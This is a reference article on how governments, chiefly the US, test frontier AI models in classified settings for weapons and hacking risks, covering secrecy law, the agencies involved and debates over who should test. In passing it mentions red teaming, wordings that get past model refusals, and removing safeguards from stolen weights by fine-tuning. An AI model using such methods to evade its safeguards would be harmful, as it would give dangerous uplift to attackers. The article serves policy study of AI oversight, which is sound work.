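# Classified government testing of frontier AI models for national-security risks

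## What classified testing is and who does it

In classified testing, governments test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, under laws that protect state secrets. The testers want to know whether a model could help someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or break into computer systems. The models' developers, outside firms and research groups also test for these dangers, mostly without access to state secrets. A government classifies its own test when it cannot ask the questions, mark the answers or publish the score without revealing state secrets.

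### Clearances and Restricted Data

Most of what the public knows about this work concerns the United States, where presidents have set the rules on secrecy mainly by executive order. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* that these orders typically set who in the government may classify information, at what levels, and who may read it. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010) has three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Officials choose the level based on the damage a leak could do, and Top Secret is for information whose leak could cause "exceptionally grave damage".

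According to The IT Law Wiki, a person may read classified information only if the agency's head has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know the information. The official finding of eligibility is called a clearance. A clearance at any level is not enough on its own, so a cleared virologist with no need to know about warheads may not read about them.

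Places and machines need approval too. Staff keep classified material in guarded rooms and on computers with no link to the open internet, but a frontier model normally runs in a data centre that the developer owns or rents. A tester who typed a secret question into a public chatbot would be sending the secret to the company, so tests that use secret questions need a model running on approved machines. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, in Defense One, notes that government "access" to a model can mean a service that the company controls or a version that runs inside a government environment.

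A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, governs nuclear secrets, which it calls Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. Because Congress created the Restricted Data category by statute, a president cannot abolish it by executive order.

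Information about nuclear weapons, called Restricted Data, is secret from the moment it exists, even if a student works it out alone. Other information is open until an official classifies it. The Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson explain this "born secret" rule in *AI “Born Secret”?*. Their main example is from 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from interviews and public material. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it set out certain concepts together for the first time, and a court stopped publication with a preliminary injunction.

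Zhang and Henderson apply this reasoning to AI. If a model assembled bomb-building instructions from public sources, its output might well be Restricted Data, and the developer might be liable for communicating it. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can filter its outputs, they think perhaps only the outputs would be secret. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the weights themselves might be secret.

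This argument draws an analogy from a ruling that binds no other court, and the Energy Department's rules are milder than the phrase "born secret" suggests. The department can classify privately generated information only by a written decision of the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy, and must then announce the decision in the Federal Register. When officials judge new information, they must consider whether experts already know it widely, and they must not classify it if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy. They presume that basic physics and general descriptions of how plants make nuclear material are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs are classified, along with those properties of materials in a nuclear explosion that mainly interest weapon designers. It is unsettled how these rules apply to a chatbot's answer.

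Two other rules in the same regulations probably matter more to a tester. Agencies must limit access to the Energy Department's classification guides to people with a need to know, even when the guides are unclassified, so a developer cannot simply look up what is classified. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm the technical accuracy of anything in the open literature that they suspect is Restricted Data, because confirming it can do more damage than the text did. By the same logic, a cleared physicist reveals a secret by telling a company's staff that their model answered a weapons question correctly.

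### Why a test becomes secret

Three different things can make a test secret, and they call for different remedies.

Evaluators need an answer key to grade a model's description of a weapon component, and for nuclear weapons that key may contain Restricted Data.

Threat intelligence is another kind of classified material used in these tests. If officials know that a group wants a particular poison and is stuck at a particular step, a question about that step makes an excellent test. But anyone who sees the question could learn what the government knows, and perhaps how it found out. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024) ordered nuclear tests of AI in facilities that could use both kinds of material, "restricted data and relevant classified threat information".

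The remaining reason has nothing to do with the questions. A tester could take every one of them from a public textbook and still end up with a list of the models that write the best attack code and the wordings that get past their refusals. An attacker would very much like to read that. (Embarrassment is not a lawful reason, at least for nuclear information: the regulations forbid officials to classify it in order to hide errors or spare an agency's blushes.)

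These secrets stay sensitive for different lengths of time. The regulations rule out automatic declassification of Restricted Data, so a weapon design can stay secret for generations. Intelligence about a group loses most of its value once the group breaks up or its methods become common knowledge. A test result probably loses its sensitivity fastest, since there is little left to protect once the developer has fixed the flaw or withdrawn the model. Results for open-weight models are the exception, because nobody can recall the copies.

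### What the testers measure

The best-known method is red teaming, in which experts act as adversaries and try to get harmful help from a model. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Testers also use automated evaluations, in which a computer scores the model on a fixed set of questions or tasks. These are easy to repeat on each new model.

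With either, a government mostly wants to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other tools and sources available. For example, if 10 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory plan with a search engine, and 25 out of another 100 complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A model that recites a textbook perfectly may give no uplift, since the novice could have opened the textbook. The 2023 order used a similar idea to define dangerous models, which included those capable of "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

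Testers often ask for a model without its safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. They learn little about what a model knows when it refuses to answer. Users also find wordings that get past safeguards, and a thief who stole the model's weights could remove its safeguards through further training. Biden's 2023 definition accordingly counted a model as dangerous even if its developer supplied it with safeguards. The 2024 memorandum called for tests for nuclear risks on models both as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training that can bring out hidden ability. Developers "frequently" hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 statement from NIST, the US standards institute.

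A government needs to test the model with its safeguards removed to learn what the system can do, and the version on sale to learn what an ordinary user can get out of it. The model without safeguards would be dangerous if stolen or leaked, which is a reason for tight security even when every test question is public.

### The testers

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nuclear security. The Axios article *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that the NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Much of the government's weapons expertise is in the national laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. The Energy Department owns these laboratories,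 but contractors run nearly all of them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, and the main point of contact for developers. It is part of NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that it has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most documents on its testing use the name CAISI.

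The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, its director decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Defense One reported that the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models."

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that does work comparable to CAISI's. Private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are outside government and independent of the developer. Their work is part of private assurance, which also includes audits and certification.

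### How the United States divided the work

Biden first assigned this work in his executive order of October 2023. He gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan tools for judging whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats, and told it to consult third-party evaluators as appropriate. He told the Commerce Department to write guidelines for red teaming. Developers were to do most of the testing. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences) had to report its red-team results to the government.

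A year later, the White House memorandum of October 24, 2024 (NSM-25) separated unclassified tests from classified ones more clearly and set out a separate testing arrangement for each risk.

| Danger | Open tests | Classified tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | Commerce, through the later CAISI | NSA |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy, mainly through NNSA | Energy, mainly through NNSA |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce, through the later CAISI | No single lead |

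Testing was voluntary for developers throughout. The nuclear assignment was the most specific. NNSA was to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests and develop the technical and legal means to move companies' models into them quickly. The Energy Department was to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it at the right level of classification. At least once a year, the department was to send the president its findings, any corrective action it recommended, and a statement on whether its methods were good enough.

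Biden asked for much less on chemical and biological weapons. Energy, Homeland Security and the Commerce unit were to draw up a roadmap for classified tests, with safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. Energy was also to set up a pilot project with suitable facilities. The deadlines ranged from 120 to 270 days, so they all fell after the change of president in January 2025.

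President Trump revoked the 2023 order on taking office but left the memorandum in place for the time being. In July 2025 his administration set out its own scheme in the AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies (reproduced by the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks, working with agencies that had expertise in weapons and hacking. It did not distinguish between open and classified tests, and the distinction has blurred in practice. The agreements that CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 support testing in classified environments.

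In June 2026, Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the earlier memorandum and its related guidance (section 3(f)). An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes the old memorandum as outdated and a burden on AI adoption.

The new directive is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers, and its published text contains no equivalent of the old nuclear, chemical and biological assignments. It orders defence and intelligence chiefs to submit standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels" within 120 days, but this seems to refer more to systems the government itself uses than to whether a commercial model could help a terrorist. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may contain more. The directive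 leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so NNSA can presumably go on testing, but the public instruction to do so is gone. Hacking is the only danger for which a public presidential order still names a body to do classified testing.

Five White House documents, including Executive Order 14409, have shaped this work in under three years, but none settles who should do it or whether any part should be permanently reserved for the state. Even "the state" is a loose term here, because contractors run the laboratories that hold the nuclear secrets. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects to taking high-stakes AI outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith". When testing is secret, the public has to take a good deal of it on faith.

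## The case that part of this testing must stay with the state

Officials, developers and academics each hold parts of an argument that some of this testing must always belong to the state. In its strongest form it has six premises:

1. A tester cannot grade an answer without knowing the correct one, and in weapons design the correct answer is secret.
2. Harmless facts can add up to a secret, and only someone who knows the secret can tell when they have.
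3. A private firm that draws weapons information out of a model may itself create Restricted Data and break the law.
4. Only the state knows what real adversaries are attempting and what they lack.
5. Decisions on national security need a body that is answerable for them.
6. None of this changes as models improve.

People who accept these premises tend to conclude that "the state must do it". That phrase conflates three claims (that the state must own the secret, run the test or decide on the result), and a premise that supports one may not support the others.

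### Owning, running and deciding

Owning the secret means holding the answer key or the intelligence report and controlling who sees it. Running the test means putting questions to the model and marking its answers. Deciding on the result means ruling officially on whether the model is dangerous and what should happen next.

One body can do all of this, but it doesn't have to. In the nuclear work with Anthropic, the NNSA kept the secret information and its staff ran the tests. The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read. Anthropic built a filter from the list and used it on its users' conversations.

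*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides the work in much the same way. It splits an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and looks at who does each in nine existing auditing regimes. One of the nine, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, is a good comparison because the information is restricted and the possible harm is catastrophic. Public bodies, private auditors and the plant operators all help develop those audits, and the operators' staff collect evidence alongside officials, but only public bodies judge it.

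Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, add that taking part in a test does not give a group authority over it. In the twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by state AI institutes that they studied, groups that designed an evaluation without controlling its computing, funding and model access had at most partial independence. None of these tests was classified, but the point also applies to classified testing, because a government can hold all the nuclear secrets and still depend on a company for access to the model.

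### Marking secret answers

Premise 1 is strongest for nuclear weapons design. A tester without the classified information needed to check a model's answer can record whether the model refuses and whether its answer sounds expert, but cannot tell a working design from a wrong one presented confidently. The tester may therefore raise a false alarm or miss a real danger.

Anthropic has written that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes this evaluation "challenging for a private company acting alone". In statements to Axios in 2024, Marina Favaro, the company's national-security policy lead, said the government has "unique expertise", and Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, said the agency's expertise is "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". These statements are weaker than the claim that part of the testing must stay with the state, because a challenging evaluation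 may still be possible for a company, and an agency can support a test that somebody else runs. Both speakers also had an interest in the partnership, since Anthropic was seeking government customers at the time and Smith spoke for the agency doing the work.

Because the correct answers are classified, whoever grades a model's answers must be cleared to see them, though that person could work for a contractor. A private firm could put the questions to the model and pass the transcripts to the NNSA. The rules forbid the agency to confirm which answers are right, so it could not return graded transcripts, but it could return a general finding or a list of warning signs. The state must own the answer key and the grader must be cleared for as long as the government keeps weapon designs secret.

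The premise applies to only some nuclear risks. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, held workshops with nuclear security experts, who told it that progress was hard without nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) concludes that testers can avoid this problem by instead studying whether a model could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant. Private firms already work in this area. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), the firm Nemesys Insights ran red teaming and uplift studies for Amazon that began with how non-state groups might acquire or use illicit radiological and nuclear material.

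Premise 2 gives more support for having the state run the test. The government used this reasoning in the *Progressive* case. Zhang and Henderson recall another outsider who, like Morland, assembled a secret. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the government then classified his work. AI makes this kind of assembly easier. The 2024 White House memorandum told agencies to reconsider how they declassify and anonymise material, because AI systems had already drawn "previously inaccessible insight" from redacted and anonymised data.

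An answer key is little help against this, since nobody can list in advance every set of innocent questions whose answers would together reveal how to build a weapon. A cleared reader who knows the secret has to read the conversations throughout the test, in addition to the cleared marker at the end. Again, the reader could be a contractor.

The word "only" makes the premise too strong. Morland and Phillips had no access to secrets, yet both knew what they were assembling. Outsiders can see that the pieces are adding up to something. The premise still holds in part, because as long as the secrecy lasts, outsiders cannot find out whether the result is correct or where the government draws the line.

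### The legal risk to a private tester

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) warns that someone who extracts nuclear secrets from a model by prompting it could face criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act, though it adds that the legal questions may be new. As Zhang and Henderson explain, the Atomic Energy Act punishes people who communicate or receive Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so.

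A safety tester has no such intent, but "reason to believe" is harder to rule out. Zhang and Henderson note that the judge in the *Progressive* case seems to have assumed it once the information looked harmful. They think a developer that had publicly warned of nuclear misuse would be especially exposed, and a firm that specializes in testing for such misuse would presumably be similarly exposed. However, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the courts have never settled whether the Constitution allows the government to treat privately created information as Restricted Data.

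This premise supports the claim that the state must run the test more directly than the other five do, but it is also the least permanent, because Congress wrote the rule and could write an exception for approved testers. The rule is also not specific to private testers, since the developer whose model produced the answer runs a similar risk. The law depends on whether a person has authorisation, which the contractors who run the national laboratories already have. The premise therefore supports only the weaker claim that, under current law, an authorised tester must run the test, not that the tester must be the state.

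### What adversaries attempt and lack

Premise 4 concerns threat intelligence, such as which step a hostile group is stuck on. The NSA says its AI security centre has "extensive threat insights". Developers lack such knowledge, and the Frontier Model Forum writes that without realistic detail about threats, they find it hard to work out how harm might occur, design tests for it, and set thresholds.

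This is a much better reason for the state to own the intelligence than for it to run the tests. The 2024 memorandum separated the two roles for chemical and biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security was to supply threat information, advise on whether a proposed classified test was feasible, and help interpret the results, while the Energy Department was to provide the facilities. The White House directive that replaced the memorandum in June 2026 directs agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include sharing threat intelligence and joint red-team exercises. The stated aim of these partnerships is to protect American AI technology from theft and copying, but they also mean that officials expect to share some intelligence with companies.

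Companies have some of the relevant knowledge too. Anthropic runs its nuclear filter on a share of real conversations, so it can see attempts at misuse that an intelligence agency would otherwise miss. But governments will presumably always know things about hostile groups that companies do not, so the testing will always need the state's contribution.

### Who answers for the decision

Trump's directive says that trust in the American military rests on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. The passage is about soldiers and intelligence officers, but it extends naturally to tests of commercial models. If a government clears a model that terrorists then use, voters can remove that government, but they could not remove an auditing firm that had cleared it.

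*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) raises the more practical concern that developers want favourable results and outside evaluators may want repeat business from them. The paper favours a larger role for publicly accountable bodies the more important it is to prevent a given harm.

Premise 5 supports the claim that the state must decide on the result. It is the most durable of the six premises because it does not depend on secrets or on a particular level of technology. It gives much less support for having the state run the test, because an official can answer for a decision based on evidence that others collected. However, Thurnherr and colleagues observe that interpreting a result accurately can take extensive knowledge of how the evaluation was built. An official who receives only a score would therefore struggle to answer for a decision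 based on it.

The US government currently has a fairly small decision to make. Defense One reports that Executive Order 14409 prohibits mandatory licensing of new models and that the White House has told developers the testing programme will exclude open-weight models. The NSA director can label a model a covered frontier model but cannot stop its release on that ground.

Developers may decline to hand over a model early, but according to Breaking Defense (2026) they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, and officials have to tell them about it only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the agency decides using a benchmark "you can't see or contest". His objection shows a tension between premise 5, which requires someone answerable, and premise 1, which requires secret marking. It is hard to hold an official accountable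 for a mark that nobody outside may see.

### Academic criteria for sharing out the work

In the nine regimes that Stein and colleagues studied, public bodies tended to do more where the information was sensitive, the risks uncertain, the checking expensive and the potential harm to outsiders severe. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

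The paper therefore recommends that public bodies take a direct part in AI tests that bear on national security, use sensitive information or need deep access to the model. It would leave many simpler tests, which need only the model's answers, to a private market under public oversight. Outside experts appointed by the government also count as suitable for the critical tests, so the paper does not support a state-only core. It envisions a joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. The paper also states that it describes who does the auditing and does not measure how well the auditing works.

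Thurnherr and colleagues ask a narrower question, about who should build the tests. They first ask who is able to, given the skills, clearances, model access and money required. Among those who are able, they then ask who would be fastest, who is free of conflicts of interest, and whether a public body could detect a bad test if the builder had such a conflict. They work through three examples:

| Test | Who should build it |
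| --- | --- |
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, with deep access to the model and possibly classified data | Government bodies, in-house |
| Uplift from biological information that is not classified | Outside groups with public funding, and perhaps developers under a legal duty |
| Hacking ability, judged from the model's answers alone | Outside groups with public funding, and perhaps developers under a legal duty |

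On hacking, the United States has since gone the other way and ordered a classified benchmark.

The paper comes closest to the state-only view when it says that large-scale development with classified material is difficult for private firms, and "impossible" for the most sensitive material in some areas. Its only support for "impossible" is a footnote saying that this may depend heavily on the country. Contractors at the American national laboratories are an obvious counterexample. The paper also warns in the same passage against overestimating how much of this work needs a clearance, since much biological testing can measure, for example, how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory methods.

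Robert Trager of the University of Oxford co-wrote this paper, the study of nine regimes and the African study, so agreement among the three counts for less than three independent findings would.

### Whether better models change anything

The argument needs premise 6 to justify the word "permanent", and that premise has the fewest defenders. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA's Smith claimed it in the statements quoted above. Thurnherr and colleagues expect the answers to their questions to change over time and hope governments will eventually be able to concentrate on overseeing a private market.

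Better models weaken premise 1 in one respect. Phillips, by his own account a below-average physics student, produced a bomb design from public sources, and frontier models are now well past undergraduate physics. A private firm with a strong enough model could perhaps work out much of the answer key itself, and would then hold Restricted Data. The state would no longer be the only one able to know the answers, so the argument would rest on the law that bars others from knowing them, which Congress can change.

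The mosaic problem and the legal risk both grow as models improve, because better models combine scattered facts more readily and produce more answers that might be Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson expect smaller developers to face both problems too. They write that private conversations with officials may be enough for a handful of large companies, but smaller ones will need a clear procedure.

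They also raise the possibility that if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps stop relying on controls over information and intervene later on the path to a weapon. That would undercut the whole argument. The Frontier Model Forum's analysis is consistent with this view, since it treats obtaining nuclear material as an attacker's main obstacle and lack of knowledge as a lesser one. In that case, a secret test of what a model knows would matter much less than the security of the places that store plutonium and enriched uranium.

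## The cases for sharing the work or keeping less of it secret

Some critics accept that these tests involve real secrets but deny that the state has to run them. They want outsiders with security clearances to run or check the tests, while an agency keeps the final decision. Others think most useful testing can happen in the open and that officials should have to justify each exception.

Both camps argue mainly about Executive Order 14409 and its classified hacking benchmark. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order's voluntary review gives the government 30 days to examine a new model before other trusted partners receive it. Conclusions about testing models for hacking do not always apply to testing them for nuclear risks.

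### Cleared outsiders test, officials decide

The case for sharing the work starts with the difficulty of finding errors in a secret benchmark. Outside experts normally find a benchmark's faults by reading it and trying it out. They cannot do that with a classified one, so an error may survive for years unless a second cleared team looks for it. Such teams already exist, and the state could use them while still keeping the benchmark secret and making the decision itself.

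Mingyan (Iris) Liu makes this case in an October 2026 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, which also appears in full in the organization's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Liu mainly objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. Without an outside check, the director could label a harmless model a covered frontier model, which would delay its release and waste officials' time, or pass a dangerous one, which would then be released without the safeguards it needed. Developers also have less reason to volunteer their models if they cannot see the test or tell whether the NSA applies it equally to their rivals.

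The director's discretion has some limits. The Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security share the job of writing the benchmark. According to the think tank IAPS, the director must also consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the federal cybersecurity agency before labelling a model. But all of these are government offices, and an official can give an opinion on a result without repeating the test.

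Liu would hand the testing to federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), non-governmental bodies that work almost only for a government sponsor. The memo names four:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

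All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity, and they already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Liu cites the department's cybersecurity certification for its contractors, which the Carnegie Mellon institute helped design, as a precedent.

The argument for their independence is that an FFRDC's agreement with its sponsor restricts the outside work it can take, so AI developers do not pay it and cannot threaten to take their business elsewhere. Commercial auditors are more exposed to this pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the Enron and Wirecard scandals as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

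Liu borrows the division of labour from FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving commercial cloud services. Independent assessors examine a cloud service and report on how well it meets federal standards, and an agency official then decides whether to accept the risk. For AI models the procedure would have five steps:

1. The agencies named in the executive order write the classified benchmark.
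2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department assigns the job to an FFRDC, and the developer gives the FFRDC access directly.
3. The FFRDC tests the model on isolated computers and keeps full logs.
4. It sends its sponsor a classified report that rates the model on each standard as over the threshold, under it or undetermined, and explains the methods and their limits.
5. The NSA director decides whether the model is a covered frontier model.

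FedRAMP is an imperfect comparison because its standards are public. A cloud company can read them, prepare for the assessment and dispute the report. Under Liu's scheme, a developer still could not see the test, but it would know that someone other than the NSA had run it.

Liu admits that another layer of testers would take time and money. He suggests planning for $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, or starting with a one-year pilot. He estimates that 15 to 30 evaluations a year would take 38 to 58 staff-years of work, though he calls this staffing figure very general and hypothetical. Even the upper figure is less than 1 per cent of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress lets the Defense Department assign to its FFRDCs annually.

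Time is the harder problem. Liu says that coordination between agencies would probably take longer and that the gain in credibility is worth it, but does not estimate how much longer. Of the staff-years, 20 to 30 are for running evaluations, or about one per model. Finishing a staff-year of work in 30 days would take a dozen people working on nothing else. A team of that size is at least plausible, since Stein and colleagues assume that a single threat could need up to a dozen auditors. The Defense Department would also have to issue the assignment before the team started, and the NSA director would have to read the report after it finished. Liu rules out CAISI for this job partly because it may lack the staff to meet the 30-day limit, but an FFRDC might not meet it either.

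### Whether an FFRDC is private assurance

On a literal reading, it is, because an FFRDC is outside government and independent of the developer. But it has one main customer, which in Liu's scheme is the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The department would assign the work, pay for it and receive the report. Liu notes that FFRDCs must "fully disclose their activities to their sponsoring agency", and considers this an advantage because it lets security agencies oversee sensitive data.

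The Enron lesson also applies to FFRDCs. A sponsoring department does not profit from a particular verdict as a developer would, but it might still be unhappy to read that its own benchmark was faulty, and an FFRDC that reported this would be criticising its funder. Liu concedes that FFRDCs "are not perfectly insulated" and mentions that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has raised concerns about weak oversight, uncompetitive contracts and mission creep. Liu thinks these problems do not much reduce the centres' technical ability. That may be so, but the NSA has technical ability of its own, and the reason for bringing in an outside tester was independence.

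Counting FFRDCs as private assurance also creates a problem of definition. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore are FFRDCs sponsored by the Energy Department, so the term would cover warhead laboratories and no longer distinguish private testers from the state. It seems better to treat FFRDCs as a third kind of tester, independent of developers but only partly independent of government. Liu's proposal does little for commercial assurance firms because it prefers FFRDCs, on the grounds that ordinary contractors and academic experts lack the clearances and secure facilities.

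A sponsor outside the Defense Department would remove some of the difficulty. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new FFRDC for the Commerce Department, whose work would include evaluating models. Its budget would not come from the Defense Department, which houses the NSA, but its staff would still need the NSA's permission to see the benchmark.

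Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed combining government testing with outside checks. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have the Energy Department run classified tests of advanced models and, "to the extent feasible", arrange "classified, independent third-party assessments". Developers would have to take part or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill does not define the third parties, so they might be FFRDCs, universities or firms. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which suggests its sponsors did not regard state testing as permanent.

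### Private audits with the sensitive parts held back

Brundage and colleagues propose that private firms do most of the auditing of frontier developers, including checks on their defences against weapons misuse, while governments set standards and supervise the auditors. They argue that most government agencies struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and that a mostly private system avoids concentrating power over AI oversight in one institution. Several contributors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business under this plan.

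The proposed arrangements for sensitive material are borrowed from other industries. A few members of the audit team might read a document on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or an AI system might summarise material too sensitive to share. The public would get a redacted report, and the full version would go to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, a regulator.

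The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would put similar arrangements into law. Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety rules. The largest would also need an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to assess regularly whether those rules are good enough. The risks covered include help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons. To protect national security, a developer could make the annual auditor work on its premises and forbid note-taking. It could also redact what it publishes if it justified the redaction and sent the Commerce Department the full text.

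These rules protect the developer's secrets. They would not give an auditor access to the NNSA's answer key or the NSA's benchmark, which the developer has no right to share. Stein and colleagues come closer to solving this, since they would require security clearances for audits that look inside highly capable models. They also report that in several industries, including healthcare and aviation, public bodies learned enough from continued access to write standard guidelines, after which private auditors could take over some of the work.

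An auditor without a security clearance could still check whether the developer submitted its model for classified testing, whether the tested version was the one that went on sale, and whether the developer fixed what officials told it to fix. These checks would provide useful private assurance, but the auditor would have to trust the government's verdict on the model.

### Open testing as the rule

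The argument for openness is that more people can use a published result. A classified finding reaches some officials and perhaps the developer. If it were published, a hospital could also use it to choose a model, and an academic could notice that the test was badly designed.

Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials in June 2026, after reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. He argues that published findings give researchers work to build on, let AI companies and benchmark developers benefit from the expertise of CAISI's staff, and show businesses what to avoid (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). As an example of the last benefit, he cites CAISI's report of significant security weaknesses in the open-weight models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

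Budd does not oppose classified testing. In the letter, Budd praises the NSA's expertise, asks the two agencies to work together, and requests publication only "to the extent possible". An official could probably publish nothing and still comply with that request.

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is more concerned with power than with research. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) notes that the order does not require agencies to give Congress an unclassified summary and gives the GAO no role. Nor can anyone obtain the criteria or the results through a freedom-of-information request. Small developers, academics and journalists therefore cannot learn where the threshold lies, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently. Even a developer's own staff may not learn their model's score if they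 lack clearances.

Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies publish criteria, take comments or keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The comparison supports openness about the testing process more than it supports publishing the tests themselves. Publishing a drug's side effects does not make the drug more harmful, but publishing a hacking benchmark could show attackers which methods the government can detect. Hickok concedes this, but the GAO could inspect a classified benchmark without publishing it, and Congress could receive a summary that omits the questions, so adding two of the missing safeguards would reduce secrecy very little.

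*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes that the government keep specific technical findings secret but publish everything about the process: what kinds of ability trigger a review, how long it may last and how it ended. Export controls are a precedent. For decades officials published thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, so that companies knew their obligations, but kept their assessment methods classified. Under the proposal, developers would also receive written reasons, with narrow redactions, and could appeal to a different authority. If the review ran past its time limit, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

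A published trigger for AI is harder to write than one for encryption. De Mooy acknowledges that the usual candidate, the amount of computing used in training, is a crude screen, because developers can stay below the threshold or add dangerous abilities later with little computing.

### The most dangerous findings

Openness does the least harm in cases like Budd's DeepSeek example, where a business that reads about a product's weaknesses can buy a different product. If testers instead found a way to make a model guide a novice past the hardest step in producing a pathogen, most readers could not use the details, and the few who could would include the people the test exists to stop. Cleared nuclear testers could not publish answers marked right or wrong anyway, because a rule forbids them to confirm suspected secrets.

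The result of a classified test is less sensitive than the method used to reach it. If the NSA announced that a model had crossed its threshold, attackers would learn which model to seek out, but developers sometimes disclose this themselves. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. An attacker who knew this would probably have gained little from a government label.

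Ending classification would not make the worst findings public. Brundage and colleagues point out that details of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat models are already withheld to prevent misuse. Findings that stopped being state secrets would often become company secrets, and Hickok's complaint that outsiders cannot examine or contest the result would still apply. Stein and colleagues give a reason unrelated to weapons for keeping test questions private. They warn that the questions could end up in a model's training data, after which a good score would mean little.

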